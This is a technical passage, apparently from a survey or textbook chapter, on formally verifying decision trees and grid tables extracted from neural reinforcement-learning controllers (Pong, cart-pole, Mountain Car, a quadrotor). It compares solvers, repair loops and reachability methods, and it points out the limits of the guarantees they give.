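A decision tree translates directly into such a formula. Vasić and colleagues give a small cart-pole tree as an example, where θ is the pole's angle and ω is its angular velocity. The tree pushes the cart left when (ω < −0.033 and θ < 0.039) or (ω ≥ −0.033 and θ < −0.037), and right otherwise. The solver works with exact fractions, so the engineer doesn't have to round the thresholds, unlike with UPPAAL.

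To represent time, the formula contains a separate copy of the state for every step. In toy Pong, s₀ to s₄₀ each hold the position and velocity of the ball and the position of the paddle. The tree's thresholds and the bounces divide the state space into regions S₁, …, Sₖ, and within each region Sᵢ a linear function fᵢ gives the next state. The condition for step t is

φₜ = ⋀ᵢ (sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sᵢ ⇒ sₜ = fᵢ(sₜ₋₁)).

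The paper joins the cases with "or" instead of "and". That must be a misprint, since it would allow any motion at all. If Y₀ is the set of states with the ball in the upper half of the box, the property is

ψ = (φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ s₀ ∈ Y₀) ⇒ (s₁ ∈ Y₀ ∨ … ∨ s₄₀ ∈ Y₀).

In words, a ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps. The limit is 40 because the ball travels at most 2 × 20 units down and up, at a vertical speed of at least 1 unit per step. Z3 searches for values that satisfy the negation of ψ. If it finds any, they describe a complete losing run. If it proves that there are none, the ball always returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies again, so checking 40 steps is enough to prove that the tree never loses.

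UPPAAL records the zones it has reached and continues until no step leads to a new one, so it needs no limit on the length of a run. A formula covers only as many steps as it has copies of the state, unless an additional argument extends the result, as the ball's return does here. The formula also has no clocks. It treats every step as equally long and leaves out the motion between two decisions.

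Because of the limit, the check can miss a fault. In the braking example, a formula covering only the first ten seconds would show no crash under the 25 m rule, because the earliest possible crash comes in the eleventh second.

### The losing run and its repair

Z3 found a losing run for the 31-node tree. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The 50 perfect runs were weak evidence, since a controller that loses one game in a hundred has a 60% chance of winning 50 in a row.

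Bastani and colleagues examined the run by hand and found two repairs. The first added a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the region where the tree had gone wrong. The second left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 to 9 units. Z3 proved for each repair that no losing run remains, and every check took less than 5 seconds. The longer paddle changes the plant, so the second proof does not cover the original game, where the original tree can still lose.

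According to a footnote in the paper, the original network did not have this counterexample, so the extraction had introduced the fault. The researchers had "no way of knowing" whether the network had others. Replaying a counterexample on the network is easy and worth doing, but it only shows what happens from that one start. Neither repair changed the network. The repaired tree was proved never to lose, while the evidence for the network was 50 perfect runs and one more start that it survived, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree to play.

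Extracted trees can also be safe when the network they imitate is not. In 2024, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues studied a network that steers a small robot and can drive it into a wall (*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*). The trees they trained to imitate it were safe, because they turned the robot at the last step, where the network drove on. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training. Verifying only the trees and then deploying the network would have put an unsafe controller on the robot. A proof about the trees applies to the network only under additional conditions, which a later section covers.

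### Ten steps of cart-pole

In the cart-pole task, a controller keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart under it to the left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to do this while moving the cart to the right, and the pole stayed up for all 200 steps in each of 100 runs. A decision tree with one comparison did equally well.

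They wanted to prove that the pole never tips beyond a certain angle. Because this property has no time limit and the motion is nonlinear, they had Z3 check only the first ten steps, using a linear approximation that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. All four state variables started between −0.05 and 0.05. The proof took 1.5 seconds and covers a twentieth of a normal run. It applies only to the linear model, not to the simulator, because the formula contains no bound on the approximation error. Vasić and colleagues repeated the check for their combined trees with the same two simplifications, and all of the trees passed, in 5.5 to 336 seconds.

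Longer checks give less favourable results. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new VIPER trees for the standard version of the task, in which a run fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. Their verifier represents the possible starting states as a four-dimensional box and splits it along the tree's thresholds so that each piece has a single action. It then computes where the nonlinear dynamics take each piece in one step, enlarging the result slightly so that it includes every reachable state.

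König and colleagues tested three VIPER trees and three controllers of another tree-based type, all with nearly perfect scores. The verifier proved all six safe for the first ten steps, but it could not prove any of them safe for 200, and for one it got no further than step 27. Some of these results could be false alarms, because the enlarged boxes contain states that no run reaches. The verifier also sometimes ran out of memory. But König and colleagues found real failures in two of the VIPER trees. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

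Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that the cart-pole controller is stable, meaning that the pole and cart settle at the target position. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, despite perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers therefore replaced the network with a classical controller computed from the equations of motion and extracted a three-node tree from it. They proved this tree stable for all starts within 0.03 of the target in each variable, using a polynomial approximation of the motion. This proof is often cited along with the others, but its tree was not extracted from a neural network.

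### Five states of Atari Pong

For the real Atari game, Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the ball and the opponent move, so they could not check whole runs and instead checked the robustness of single decisions. A tree is ε-robust at a state if changing each input by up to ε never changes the action. To find the largest such ε, the method takes each leaf with a different action, computes the distance to the nearest state that reaches it, and keeps the smallest distance.

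They did this for the 769-node tree at five randomly chosen states. Each state took just under 2.9 seconds, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. The result applies only to the rules at those five states, and it does not show that the actions are right. In the braking example, at a reading of 37 m, the safe 30 m rule has an ε of 7 m, while the 25 m rule, which crashes the car, has an ε of 12 m.

The network this tree was extracted from takes the screen image as input, while the tree takes a few numbers computed from that image, such as the position and speed of the ball. Even a complete proof about the tree would therefore not have covered the image processing.

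### How much easier trees are to verify

Bastani and colleagues used the same five states to compare trees with networks. They trained another network that takes the same inputs as the tree and measured its robustness with Reluplex, a solver for neural networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. They also ran Reluplex at a precision of only 0.1, whereas the tree's values were accurate to 0.00001.

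Solvers that verify neural networks have improved since then, but mostly at checking single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes single-step checks as the most mature type. Checks of whole runs still scale poorly because they must also cover the plant and a growing number of steps.

Jain and colleagues compared tree ensembles and neural networks on whole runs. In an ensemble, several trees each score every action, and the ensemble picks the action with the highest total. The ensembles learned from the networks on planning problems such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and storing aircraft parts for Airbus.

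Their method, predicate abstraction, sorts states into groups according to a few conditions and explores the groups instead of the individual states. For the water tank, the conditions "at least 90 cm" and "at least 100 cm" give three groups: low, high and overflowing. From a low level, the pump adds at most 10 cm before the next reading, so the water can reach the high group but cannot overflow. At a high level, the pump is off and the water falls. No step leads to the overflowing group, which proves the rule safe. In larger problems, a solver checks for each pair of groups whether the controller can move from some state in the first to some state in the second. This is an over-approximation, so a path to an unsafe group may not correspond to any real run. If it does not, the method adds a condition that splits the groups further and repeats the check.

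With one exception, the ensembles were faster to verify than the networks, often by orders of magnitude. Some took seconds, while the check of the corresponding network reached the 12-hour limit. Fidelity was close to 100% on most problems, so the speedup did not come from the ensembles learning much cruder behaviour. Except on the smallest block-stacking problems, Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles, was at least ten times faster than general-purpose solvers, including Z3, which Bastani and colleagues had used.

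In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), Schubert and Höller reduced the times further. Their program stores large sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions that share identical parts. It starts with all initial states, repeatedly adds every state the controller can reach in one more step, and stops when it finds an unsafe state or no new states. Like UPPAAL's search, this covers runs of any length.

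For one ensemble that stacks six blocks, Schubert and Höller's best method took 12 seconds, while predicate abstraction took 2,118 seconds. The search needed 80 steps to complete, eight times as many as a ten-step formula would have covered. The method failed on two other ensembles that a slower variant could verify. For one ensemble with eight blocks, no method gave an answer, and Schubert and Höller could only rule out unsafe runs of up to 28 steps. All these problems have whole-number variables and discrete steps, which makes them simpler than a timed automaton with clocks.

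### Finding faults, fixing them and verifying again

Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand and suggested automatic repair as future work. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues automated repair for tree ensembles. Their method searches for unsafe runs by simulation, identifies the decisions responsible, changes the trees and repeats. When the simulations find no new faults, a verifier checks for any that remain and returns an unsafe run if there is one. The search and diagnosis methods come from an earlier paper by Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*.

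They define a fault as a decision that can lead from a state where safety is still achievable to one where it is not. In the counterexample to the 25 m braking rule, the fault is the decision to cruise at 25.5 m, more than two seconds before the crash. Braking at that point would stop the car with at least 5.5 m to spare. One second later, at 15.5 m, braking can no longer guarantee a stop in time.

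The repair changes the scores in the leaves as little as possible. Suppose that at 25.5 m one tree gives "cruise" 0.5 and "brake" 0.4, and a second tree gives them 0.4 and 0.3. The totals are 0.9 for "cruise" and 0.7 for "brake", so the decision is to cruise. Raising one of the "brake" scores by slightly more than 0.2 reverses it. An optimization program finds the smallest set of changes that corrects all known faults at once, and adds a new tree if the existing ones cannot separate two conflicting cases.

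Changing a leaf also affects the other states that reach it, which helped in one of the Airbus problems. The original ensemble there was unsafe from every start. Correcting only the exact states with known faults left it unsafe from 79% of starts, while changing the leaves reduced this to zero. A verifier then took 4 minutes to prove the repaired ensemble safe.

The verifier proved the ensemble safe in six of the 21 problems in the main table. In 12 others the ensemble became safer, but the verifier ran out of time or memory. Simulation alone usually found the faults, but in one problem, about a truck on icy roads, it left 29% of starts unsafe. Only the verifier's counterexample led to the repair that made that ensemble provably safe.

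The loop checks only safety, not whether the controller still performs its task. In one block-stacking problem, the original ensemble was unsafe from 1.3% of starts and reached its goal in 92% of runs. Cascioli and colleagues found no unsafe starts after the repair, but the ensemble then reached its goal in only 37% of runs because it often moved in circles.

König and colleagues use counterexamples for further training instead of editing leaves. They trace each counterexample back to earlier states and start half of the new training runs from there. For cart-pole, they go back ten steps. This raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, while the same training without counterexamples reached 85. No controller was proved safe for the full 200 steps, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a simpler task, driving a car out of a valley, they trace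 each counterexample back to the start of the run. There, 53 of 60 training runs produced a controller that provably reaches the goal from every starting state.

A successful repair can also lower an ensemble's fidelity to its network. If the ensemble copied a dangerous decision from the network, correcting that decision makes the two disagree. The six proofs by Cascioli and colleagues apply only to the repaired ensembles, and the original networks still have any faults that the trees copied from them.

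## Temporal-logic checks on a network reduced to a grid

One can also simplify a network by cutting the state space into equal boxes and recording one action for each box. The boxes are fixed in advance, whereas a decision tree's thresholds depend on the training data. Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, extract such a table from a trained network. They combine it with a model of the plant to form a finite graph of boxes, then check the graph against LTL formulas with the model-checking library Spot. These formulas can express liveness as well as safety. If the graph is complete, the result covers runs of any length, unlike the ten-step cart-pole proofs.

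### One action for each box

One of their test systems is Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb the right-hand hill. The state is the car's position p and velocity v, and each box measures 0.0001 in both. *Trainify*, a related paper by Jin, Tian and colleagues, gives the ranges as −1.2 to 0.6 for p and −0.07 to 0.07 for v. The full grid therefore has 18,000 × 1,400 boxes, or about 25 million.

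To fill in a box, the method draws five states from it at random and runs the network on each. If at least four of the five actions agree, the method records that action in the table. Otherwise it draws five new states. The threshold comes from a significance test with a chosen limit of 20%. If two actions were equally common in the box, a given one would come up at least four times in five draws with a probability of 6/32, or 18.75%.

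This vote applies only to Mountain Car, where the controller chooses from a few fixed actions. In the other three systems the action is a number or a list of numbers, and the table contains the average of the five outputs.

If the network chooses each of two actions in half of a box, drawing again is equally likely to settle on either one. Each round has a 37.5% chance of producing a clear winner, so the sampling soon stops. A second extraction could produce a different table, so an engineer who wants to rely on the proof must store the actions drawn during the check.

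### From the table to a graph

The next step is to compute where each box can move in one control period. In Mountain Car, the new position and velocity are

p′ = p + v and v′ = v + a − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where a is 0.001 if the car accelerates to the right. The Mountain Car proof starts from the box with p between −0.5 and −0.4999 and v between 0 and 0.0001. If the recorded action there is to accelerate to the right, p′ lies between −0.5 and −0.4998, and v′ between about 0.00082 and 0.00092. These ranges touch two boxes in each direction, so the method widens the result to four whole boxes and adds an edge to each. It then repeats the calculation from those boxes until it finds no new ones.

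The widened region is an over-approximation. The states the car can reach from the first box in one step cover about the area of one box, so roughly three quarters of the area of the four successor boxes is unreachable in that step.

The graph includes every real run only if the computed ranges are wide enough. *Trainify* computes them with SciPy, a general numerical library whose optimizers can miss the true maximum. One range in the paper's worked example is too narrow. For p between 0 and 0.2, v between 0 and 0.02 and a = 0.001, the example gives a highest new velocity of 0.0165, but a car at p = 0.2 and v = 0.02 reaches 0.0189. Both values fall into the same box on the example's coarse grid, so the error doesn't change the graph. On a grid as fine as the one for Mountain Car, it would leave out some successors.

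Checking a formula also requires knowing which propositions are true in each box, but a proposition can be true in one part of a box and false in another. Jin, Wang and Zhang replace such a box with two copies, one in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false. A box with m undecided propositions gets 2ᵐ copies. They call this refinement, but the copies have the same size and edges as the original box. A real run always matches one of the copies, so the graph still includes that run.

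The copies matter for the first Mountain Car formula, which requires a velocity above 0.01 whenever p = 0.2. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had used a simpler rule that counts a proposition as true only if it holds throughout the box. Under that rule, p = 0.2 would be false everywhere because no box lies entirely at p = 0.2, and the formula would hold no matter how the car moved.

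Spot then translates the negation of the formula into an automaton and searches the graph for a path that the automaton accepts. For "the car eventually passes 0.5", it looks for an infinite path on which the car never passes 0.5. Because the graph is finite, such a path must eventually enter a loop.

### Results for four systems

The pendulum controller has to keep a pole upright. In Tora, the controller steadies a cart on a spring by rotating an arm. In the platoon, four cars follow one another closely, with gaps d₁, d₂ and d₃.

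| System | Formula | Boxes | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | □(p = 0.2 ⇒ v > 0.01) | 1.2 million | proved | 2,687 s |
| Mountain Car | ◇(p > 0.5) | 1.2 million | proved | 2,691 s |
| Pendulum | □(angle between −90° and 90°) | 728 | proved | 5 s |
| Pendulum | □(angle < 0 ⇒ ◇(angular velocity > 0)) | 728 | not proved | 6 s |
| Tora | □(all four variables between −2 and 2) | 1 million | holds for 24 steps | 2,731 s |
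| Platoon | □(d₁ > 0 and d₂ > 0 and d₃ > 0) | 9,721 | proved | 154 s |

Building the graph takes most of the time, so two formulas about the same system take almost equally long to check. The method visits only the boxes reachable from the start, which make up about 5% of the grid in Mountain Car. The platoon has seven variables, but its runs stay within fewer than 10,000 boxes.

In Tora, the runs spread out, and the search stopped at its limit of one million boxes. The permitted region alone contains 400⁴ boxes, or 25.6 billion. The paper's results table marks the property as verified, but the guarantee covers only the first 24 steps.

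Each of these results covers a single box of starting states. For Mountain Car, the box contains starting positions within 0.0001 of each other. *Verisig* (2018), which analyses the network itself, considers starting positions from −0.6 to −0.4, a range 2,000 times as wide. The pendulum starts almost upright and at rest, or nearly so, so its proof does not cover swinging the pole up. Tora starts at the equilibrium that its controller is meant to reach, so the check only covers whether the cart drifts away from it.

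### Why the liveness proof failed

In the water tank example, the same graph can be used to prove a safety property but not a liveness property. Suppose the boxes are 10 cm high and the table switches the pump off when the level is from 90 to 100 cm and on when it is lower. In one control period of 5 seconds, the pump adds 10 cm, so the box from 80 to 90 leads exactly to the box from 90 to 100. With the pump off, the water falls by 5 cm, so the box from 90 to 100 leads to levels from 85 to 95. Widening this range to whole boxes gives the two boxes from 80 to 100. No edge leads to 100 cm or more, so □(level < 100) holds.

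The liveness property is that whenever the level is 90 cm or more, it eventually falls below 90 cm. In the real tank this takes at most 10 seconds. In the graph, however, the box from 90 to 100 cm is one of its own successors, so a path can stay in that box forever. Spot would report this path as a counterexample, although no real run follows it. With boxes 5 cm high, the water moves down by exactly one box in each period, so the loop disappears and the proof succeeds.

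As in the braking model, false paths can prevent a proof but cannot make a false property look true. A safety proof can still succeed if no false path reaches a forbidden state, so a system that stays well away from those states can pass on a coarse grid. A liveness proof fails if even one false loop avoids the goal, however quickly the real system gets there.

Jin, Wang and Zhang attribute the failed pendulum proof to such added paths. A nearly identical property had already failed in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, where one box on the violating path had both a correct successor and a false one in which the angular velocity was still negative. Neither paper proves the property, so whether it holds for the pendulum remains open.

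The Mountain Car result shows that liveness proofs can succeed on a grid. This one probably succeeds because the boxes are small compared with the car's movement. In the step calculated above, the velocity jumps by eight boxes, so the first box cannot be its own successor.

Smaller boxes can also allow a safety proof to succeed where larger ones fail, but they increase the number of states. *Learning on Abstract Domains* tests four grids for cart-pole with an angle limit of 0.22 radians. The check found a violation on the coarsest grid, proved safety on the next two, and reached the limit of one million boxes on the finest without an answer. Each grid had a newly trained network, so box size may not be the only reason the results differ.

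### Which system the proof covers

Jin, Wang and Zhang write that properties verified on the graph "are also true in the original control system". This is correct if the table controls that system and the computed ranges are wide enough. It does not follow if the network is in control, because the network may choose different actions for states in the same box, and five samples cannot rule that out.

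The network from the first section wrongly leaves the pump on between 95 and 96 cm, a tenth of the box from 90 to 100 cm. The probability that five random samples all miss this range is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and if one sample hits it, "off" still wins the vote four to one. When repeated rounds are included, the table records "off" in more than 99.9% of cases. Spot then proves that the tank never overflows when the table controls the pump, although it can overflow when the network does.

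More samples would not help, because "off" is the network's true majority action in this box and the vote discards the minority action that causes the overflow.

The table can also be worse than the network. Suppose the boxes are 4 cm high and the network correctly switches the pump off at 90 cm. In the box from 88 to 92 cm, the network chooses each action for half the levels, so the draw may give "on" for the whole box. A reading of 91 cm then leads to 101 cm, and the tank overflows, which the network would have prevented.

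Averaging has a similar weakness. If a network steers left around an obstacle from states in one half of a box and right from states in the other half, the average action may be to drive straight ahead. Small boxes make this less likely but do not rule it out.

Two related papers, also co-written by Jin and Zhang, make more cautious claims. *Learning on Abstract Domains* notes, as one drawback of extraction, that the result may not be equivalent to the network. *Trainify* calls its own grid check "not applicable" to ordinarily trained networks, because such a network may choose different actions for states in the same box.

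Both papers train the network on the grid from the start. The network receives the limits of the current box instead of the exact state, so it cannot distinguish states in the same box. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, build the grid into the network's first layer. They consider it "almost intractable" to find the regions in which a finished network always takes the same action. With this training, the table and the network are the same function, so a proof about one covers the other, though the proof still depends on the model of the plant. Engineers must plan for verification before training and cannot apply the method to an existing network.

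Using a fixed action for each box also requires many boxes. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues instead train networks that apply a linear formula within each box. For cart-pole, this reduced the number of boxes needed to reach the target reward from 254 to 16.

### The comparison with ReachNN*

The tool ReachNN* analyses the network itself. As Fan, Huang and colleagues explain in *ReachNN*, it approximates the network by a polynomial in each control period and computes a guaranteed bound on the error. It then uses both to calculate which states the plant can reach.

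ReachNN* also evaluates the network at sample points, but it combines the results with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Its error limit therefore also holds between the samples, which the five-sample vote does not guarantee. The tool returns "unknown" if the calculated states only partly overlap the target, often because the over-approximation has grown too large.

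Jin, Wang and Zhang compared the two methods on liveness properties. B1 and B2 are standard two-variable test systems in which the controller must reach a target region. The sizes are hidden layers × neurons per layer.

| System | Network size | Table and Spot | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 × 20 | 389 s | unknown |
| B1 | 2 × 100 | 401 s | unknown |
| B2 | 2 × 20 | 91 s | 22 s |
| B2 | 2 × 100 | 96 s | 105 s |
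| Mountain Car | 2 × 16 | 2,567 s | unknown |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 200 | 2,574 s | unknown |

The times for the table hardly change with the size of the network, and Jin, Wang and Zhang present this as an advantage. The times are stable because the method uses the network only to supply the sampled actions. The later steps work on the table, whose number of boxes depends on the grid and the plant's movement. The two time columns therefore measure proofs about different controllers. For the smaller B2 network, ReachNN* took 22 seconds to complete a proof about the network, while the other method took 91 seconds to complete one about its table. Where ReachNN* returned "unknown", the table's proof does not show whether the property holds for the network.

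Other tools might still have verified the networks that gave those unknown results. *Trainify* reports that Verisig 2.0 proved that ordinarily trained Mountain Car networks of the same two sizes reach the hilltop, taking 45.5 seconds for the smaller network and 3,709 seconds for the larger. *POLAR* (2021), discussed in a later section, took 25 seconds on a B1 network of the type and size for which ReachNN* had no answer. Verisig 2.0 took about 80 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one, which shows why a table is attractive.

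ReachNN* has an option to retrain the network to imitate the original with a smaller Lipschitz constant, which makes the analysis more precise. This changes the controller, so the resulting proof covers only the retrained network. In one example, the analysis of the original network returned "unknown" after 12,718 seconds, while the retrained one passed in 103 seconds.

### The case for using the table

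For the same reason, the case for the grid method is strongest when the table itself controls the plant. Jin, Wang and Zhang ran each table and each network for 500 episodes. The distributions of total reward were similar, and the tables did slightly better in Mountain Car and Tora. On this evidence, replacing the network with the table would reduce performance little, if at all, in these tasks, and the proof would then apply to the controller in use. A later section covers extracted controllers in service.

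The rewards do not justify applying the proof to the network, because two controllers can earn equal rewards while choosing different actions, as with the Pong trees. Jin, Wang and Zhang do not report fidelity.

A deployed table also needs actions for states outside the verified runs. If a gust pushes the plant into a box that the search never visited, the proof does not cover what happens next. *Learning on Abstract Domains* allows for limited disturbances by enlarging each successor region. For the pendulum, allowing errors of up to 0.1 in angular velocity raised the number of boxes from about 1,100 to 10,000, and the safety property still held.

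The whole grid can be filled in advance for Mountain Car, which has 25 million boxes, but not for the platoon. Even if each of the platoon's seven variables covered a range of only 1, boxes 0.01 wide would give 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, entries. Nobody could check a table with over a million entries by reading it, although Jin, Wang and Zhang call their extracted controllers interpretable. The table's advantage over the network is that it is finite, so a model checker can go through it box by box.

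## What happens between control decisions

The formulas and grids of the last two sections record the plant's state only when the controller makes a decision, but a real plant keeps moving between decisions. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with a four-rotor drone that has to follow a planned path without leaving a safety corridor. In the paper's sketch, the drone is inside the corridor at every decision but leaves and re-enters it between two of them, so a check that covers only the decision times misses the violation.

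The drone chooses an acceleration every 0.2 seconds and keeps it constant until the next decision, so its position along each axis follows a parabola. Between two decisions, it can move unnoticed beyond both recorded positions on an axis by at most aτ²/8, where a is the acceleration along that axis and τ is the control period. In the original model from *Verisig*, the vertical acceleration is 2 m/s² up or down, so the limit is 1 cm. With a control period of 1 second, it would be 25 cm.

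For this drone, an engineer could make the corridor 1 cm narrower on each side and check only the decisions. This formula does not apply if the acceleration changes during the control period, as it does for a falling pole. Schilling and colleagues therefore calculate where the plant can be at every moment.

### The closed loop and the reach-avoid problem

Three components, (f, T, τ), describe the closed loop. The function f defines the plant's differential equations, ẋ = f(x, u), which give each state variable's rate of change in state x under action u. T is the decision tree, and τ is the control period. At times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, the tree maps the current state to an action, uₖ = T(x(kτ)). The plant then follows ẋ = f(x, uₖ) until the next decision. In this model, the tree receives the exact state and selects the action without delay, so a proof does not cover sensor errors or computing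 delays.

Every comparison in the tree has the form xᵢ ≤ c, with one variable and one constant. UPPAAL Stratego, which a later section covers, uses trees of the same form.

The question is whether every run that starts in a given set X₀ reaches a goal set G within k periods without entering an error set E on the way. This reach-avoid problem combines a safety property with a liveness property that has a deadline. In LTL, without the deadline, it is "not E until G". If runs stay in the goal once they have reached it, two conditions are enough:

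- no state that the plant can reach between time 0 and time kτ lies in E;
- every state that it can reach at time kτ lies in G.

For most nonlinear equations, no tool can compute these reachable states exactly, so the algorithm computes over-approximations called enclosures. Because an enclosure may touch E even when no reachable state does, the algorithm can prove that a tree is safe but not that it is unsafe.

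### One control period, step by step

The cart-pole tree illustrates the algorithm. The tree pushes the cart left if the pole's angle θ is at most −0.014 radians. If θ is larger, it pushes left when the angular velocity ω is at most −0.201 and right when ω is greater. The control period is 0.02 seconds. For this example, all four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05.

1. The algorithm passes this box of states down the tree. The threshold −0.014 lies within the range of θ, so it cuts the box in two. The part with θ ≤ −0.014 gets the action "left". In the other part, ω is always above −0.201, so that part stays whole and gets "right".
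2. For each part, the algorithm encloses the motion under the chosen action. One enclosure covers the whole control period and another covers its last moment.
3. The enclosure for the whole period must not touch E. The one for the last moment becomes the starting set for the next decision.
4. The algorithm repeats this for every part until the time limit, then checks that all the final sets lie in G.

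A tree with three leaves can split each set into up to three parts, so 25 periods could produce 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets. In practice, most sets lie entirely on one side of each threshold. The algorithm also keeps a set whole if all the leaves that the set reaches have the same action.

### Taylor models

The algorithm encloses the motion using Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial that approximates the motion, together with an interval that bounds the error. Qian and Platzer (2026) give a small example in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* with the equation ẋ = x². The starting value z lies between 1 and 1.25, and the motion lasts 1/8 of a time unit. The polynomial is z + z²t, and the error interval runs from −0.125 to 0.125. For z = 1.25 and t = 1/8, the polynomial gives 1.445 and the true value is 1.481, so the error is 0.036, well within the interval.

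Setting t to 1/8 gives the enclosure at the end of the period, and letting t range from 0 to 1/8 gives the enclosure for the whole period.

A tool usually doesn't know the true solution, so it needs another way to confirm that the interval is wide enough. In the example, it assumes that the error stays within ±0.125, inserts the polynomial with this error into the differential equation and integrates. The new error lies between −0.047 and 0.082. Because this range is inside the assumed one, a theorem guarantees that the true solution stays inside the Taylor model.

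The guarantee holds only if the software carries out this test correctly. Qian and Platzer wrote a program that repeats the test with formally verified arithmetic, and applied it to 17 results from three tools on standard problems without controllers. All eight results from Ariadne passed, and all nine from Flow\* and JuliaReach failed. A failed test does not show that an enclosure is wrong, but by examining the faults behind the failures, Qian and Platzer found other problems on which the tools' enclosures were wrong. *Verisig* uses Flow\*, and Schilling and colleagues built their program on JuliaReach. Qian and Platzer did not test the controllers that these two programs analyzed, so the failures do not refute the programs' proofs, but they are a reason to have the proofs checked independently.

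### Where the enclosures grow too large

Polynomials can describe how variables depend on one another, whereas a box records only a separate range for each variable. *TERA* (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026) explains that simpler shapes such as boxes quickly accumulate error over many steps, a problem called the wrapping effect. Taylor models, which use polynomials, reduce this effect.

Decision trees bring back part of the problem, because a Taylor model can have a curved shape that is difficult to cut along a threshold. Schilling and colleagues therefore replace it with a box before cutting. Suppose θ and ω are equal in every reachable state and both range from 0 to 0.04. The states form a diagonal line, but the box around them is a square. Cutting the square at θ = 0.02 leaves a part that contains the state θ = 0, ω = 0.04, which no run reaches. The algorithm then has to track such states, and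 they may cross further thresholds.

König and colleagues measured this growth in their step-by-step verifier for cart-pole. In a single step, the typical enclosure was at most 0.02% too wide in each variable. But if a set overlaps a neighbouring leaf even slightly, it produces an extra piece with a different action, so small errors can have large effects later.

One remedy is to divide the starting states into smaller sets, which are less likely to straddle a threshold. König and colleagues divided the starting states that led to the first apparent failure into 16 smaller boxes, and the verifier then got past that step in 16 of 21 cases. This requires 16 analyses instead of one.

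Another option is to replace boxes with zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes that can have slanted sides. Zonotopes follow linear motion exactly but cannot be cut exactly, while boxes have the opposite strengths. König and colleagues used boxes for cart-pole, where the action changes often, and zonotopes for Mountain Car, where position and velocity depend strongly on each other.

### From a time limit to unlimited time

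A bounded proof extends to runs of any length if the algorithm reaches a fixed point, meaning that another period adds no new states. In the water tank, levels from 80 to just under 90 cm lead to levels from 90 to just under 100 cm, and these lead to levels between 85 and 95 cm, which the algorithm has already covered. Every later period repeats motion that the algorithm has checked, so the tank never overflows.

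Comparing Taylor models is difficult, so the program looks for a fixed point only after a cut, when the sets are boxes. This was enough to find one for cart-pole. The analysis covers 25 periods, or half a second, and the fixed point extends the result to unlimited time, so the pole never leans more than 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees.

The fixed point covers only the pole's angle and angular velocity. This is enough for the pole because neither the tree nor the equations for these two variables depend on the cart's position or velocity. However, the proof does not rule out the cart leaving its track, which also counts as a failure in the standard task.

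In their plant model, Schilling and colleagues calculate the pole's angular acceleration by dividing by 2/3 + (5/11)cos²θ, where the standard cart-pole equations have 2/3 − (1/22)cos²θ. With the printed version, a push gives an upright pole only about 55% of the standard angular acceleration. This may be a misprint, but if the verification program contains it too, the proof covers a system that differs from the standard cart-pole.

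The fixed-point check does not work if the system's behaviour depends on time, because a run that returns to an earlier state may continue differently. The quadrotor follows a plan that changes direction along the way, so its proof covers only its 30 periods.

### Results and failures

Schilling and colleagues extracted all their trees from neural networks. For the quadrotor, they fitted a tree to 500 recorded decisions of the *Verisig* network. For the other systems, they used VIPER and then removed redundant nodes by hand. The acrobot is a chain of two hinged rods that has to swing its free end up to a certain height.

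| System | Tree nodes | Time limit | Proved result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 30 periods (6 s) | reaches the goal without leaving the corridor | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 25 periods (0.5 s), then unlimited | the angle stays within 0.06 radians | 15 s |
| Acrobot, smaller tree | 7 | 500 periods (100 s) | reaches the target height | 101 s |
| Acrobot, larger tree | 9 | 500 periods (100 s) | reaches the target height | 113 s |
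| Mountain Car | 9 | 200 steps | reaches the hilltop within 132 steps | 7 s |

The computing times are averages over ten runs on a laptop. The paper's text gives longer times for some systems, including 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor, but *Verification of AI-controlled systems* (Schilling, 2023) repeats the times shown here.

Some of the proofs cover few starting states. The acrobot always starts at rest, either in one exact position or with its two angles in a square 0.001 radians wide. Mountain Car starts from 30% of the usual range of positions. It also moves in discrete steps, so its proof does not cover motion between decisions.

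In a preliminary attempt, Schilling and colleagues could not use the method to verify a tree for a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down and the controller has to swing it up.

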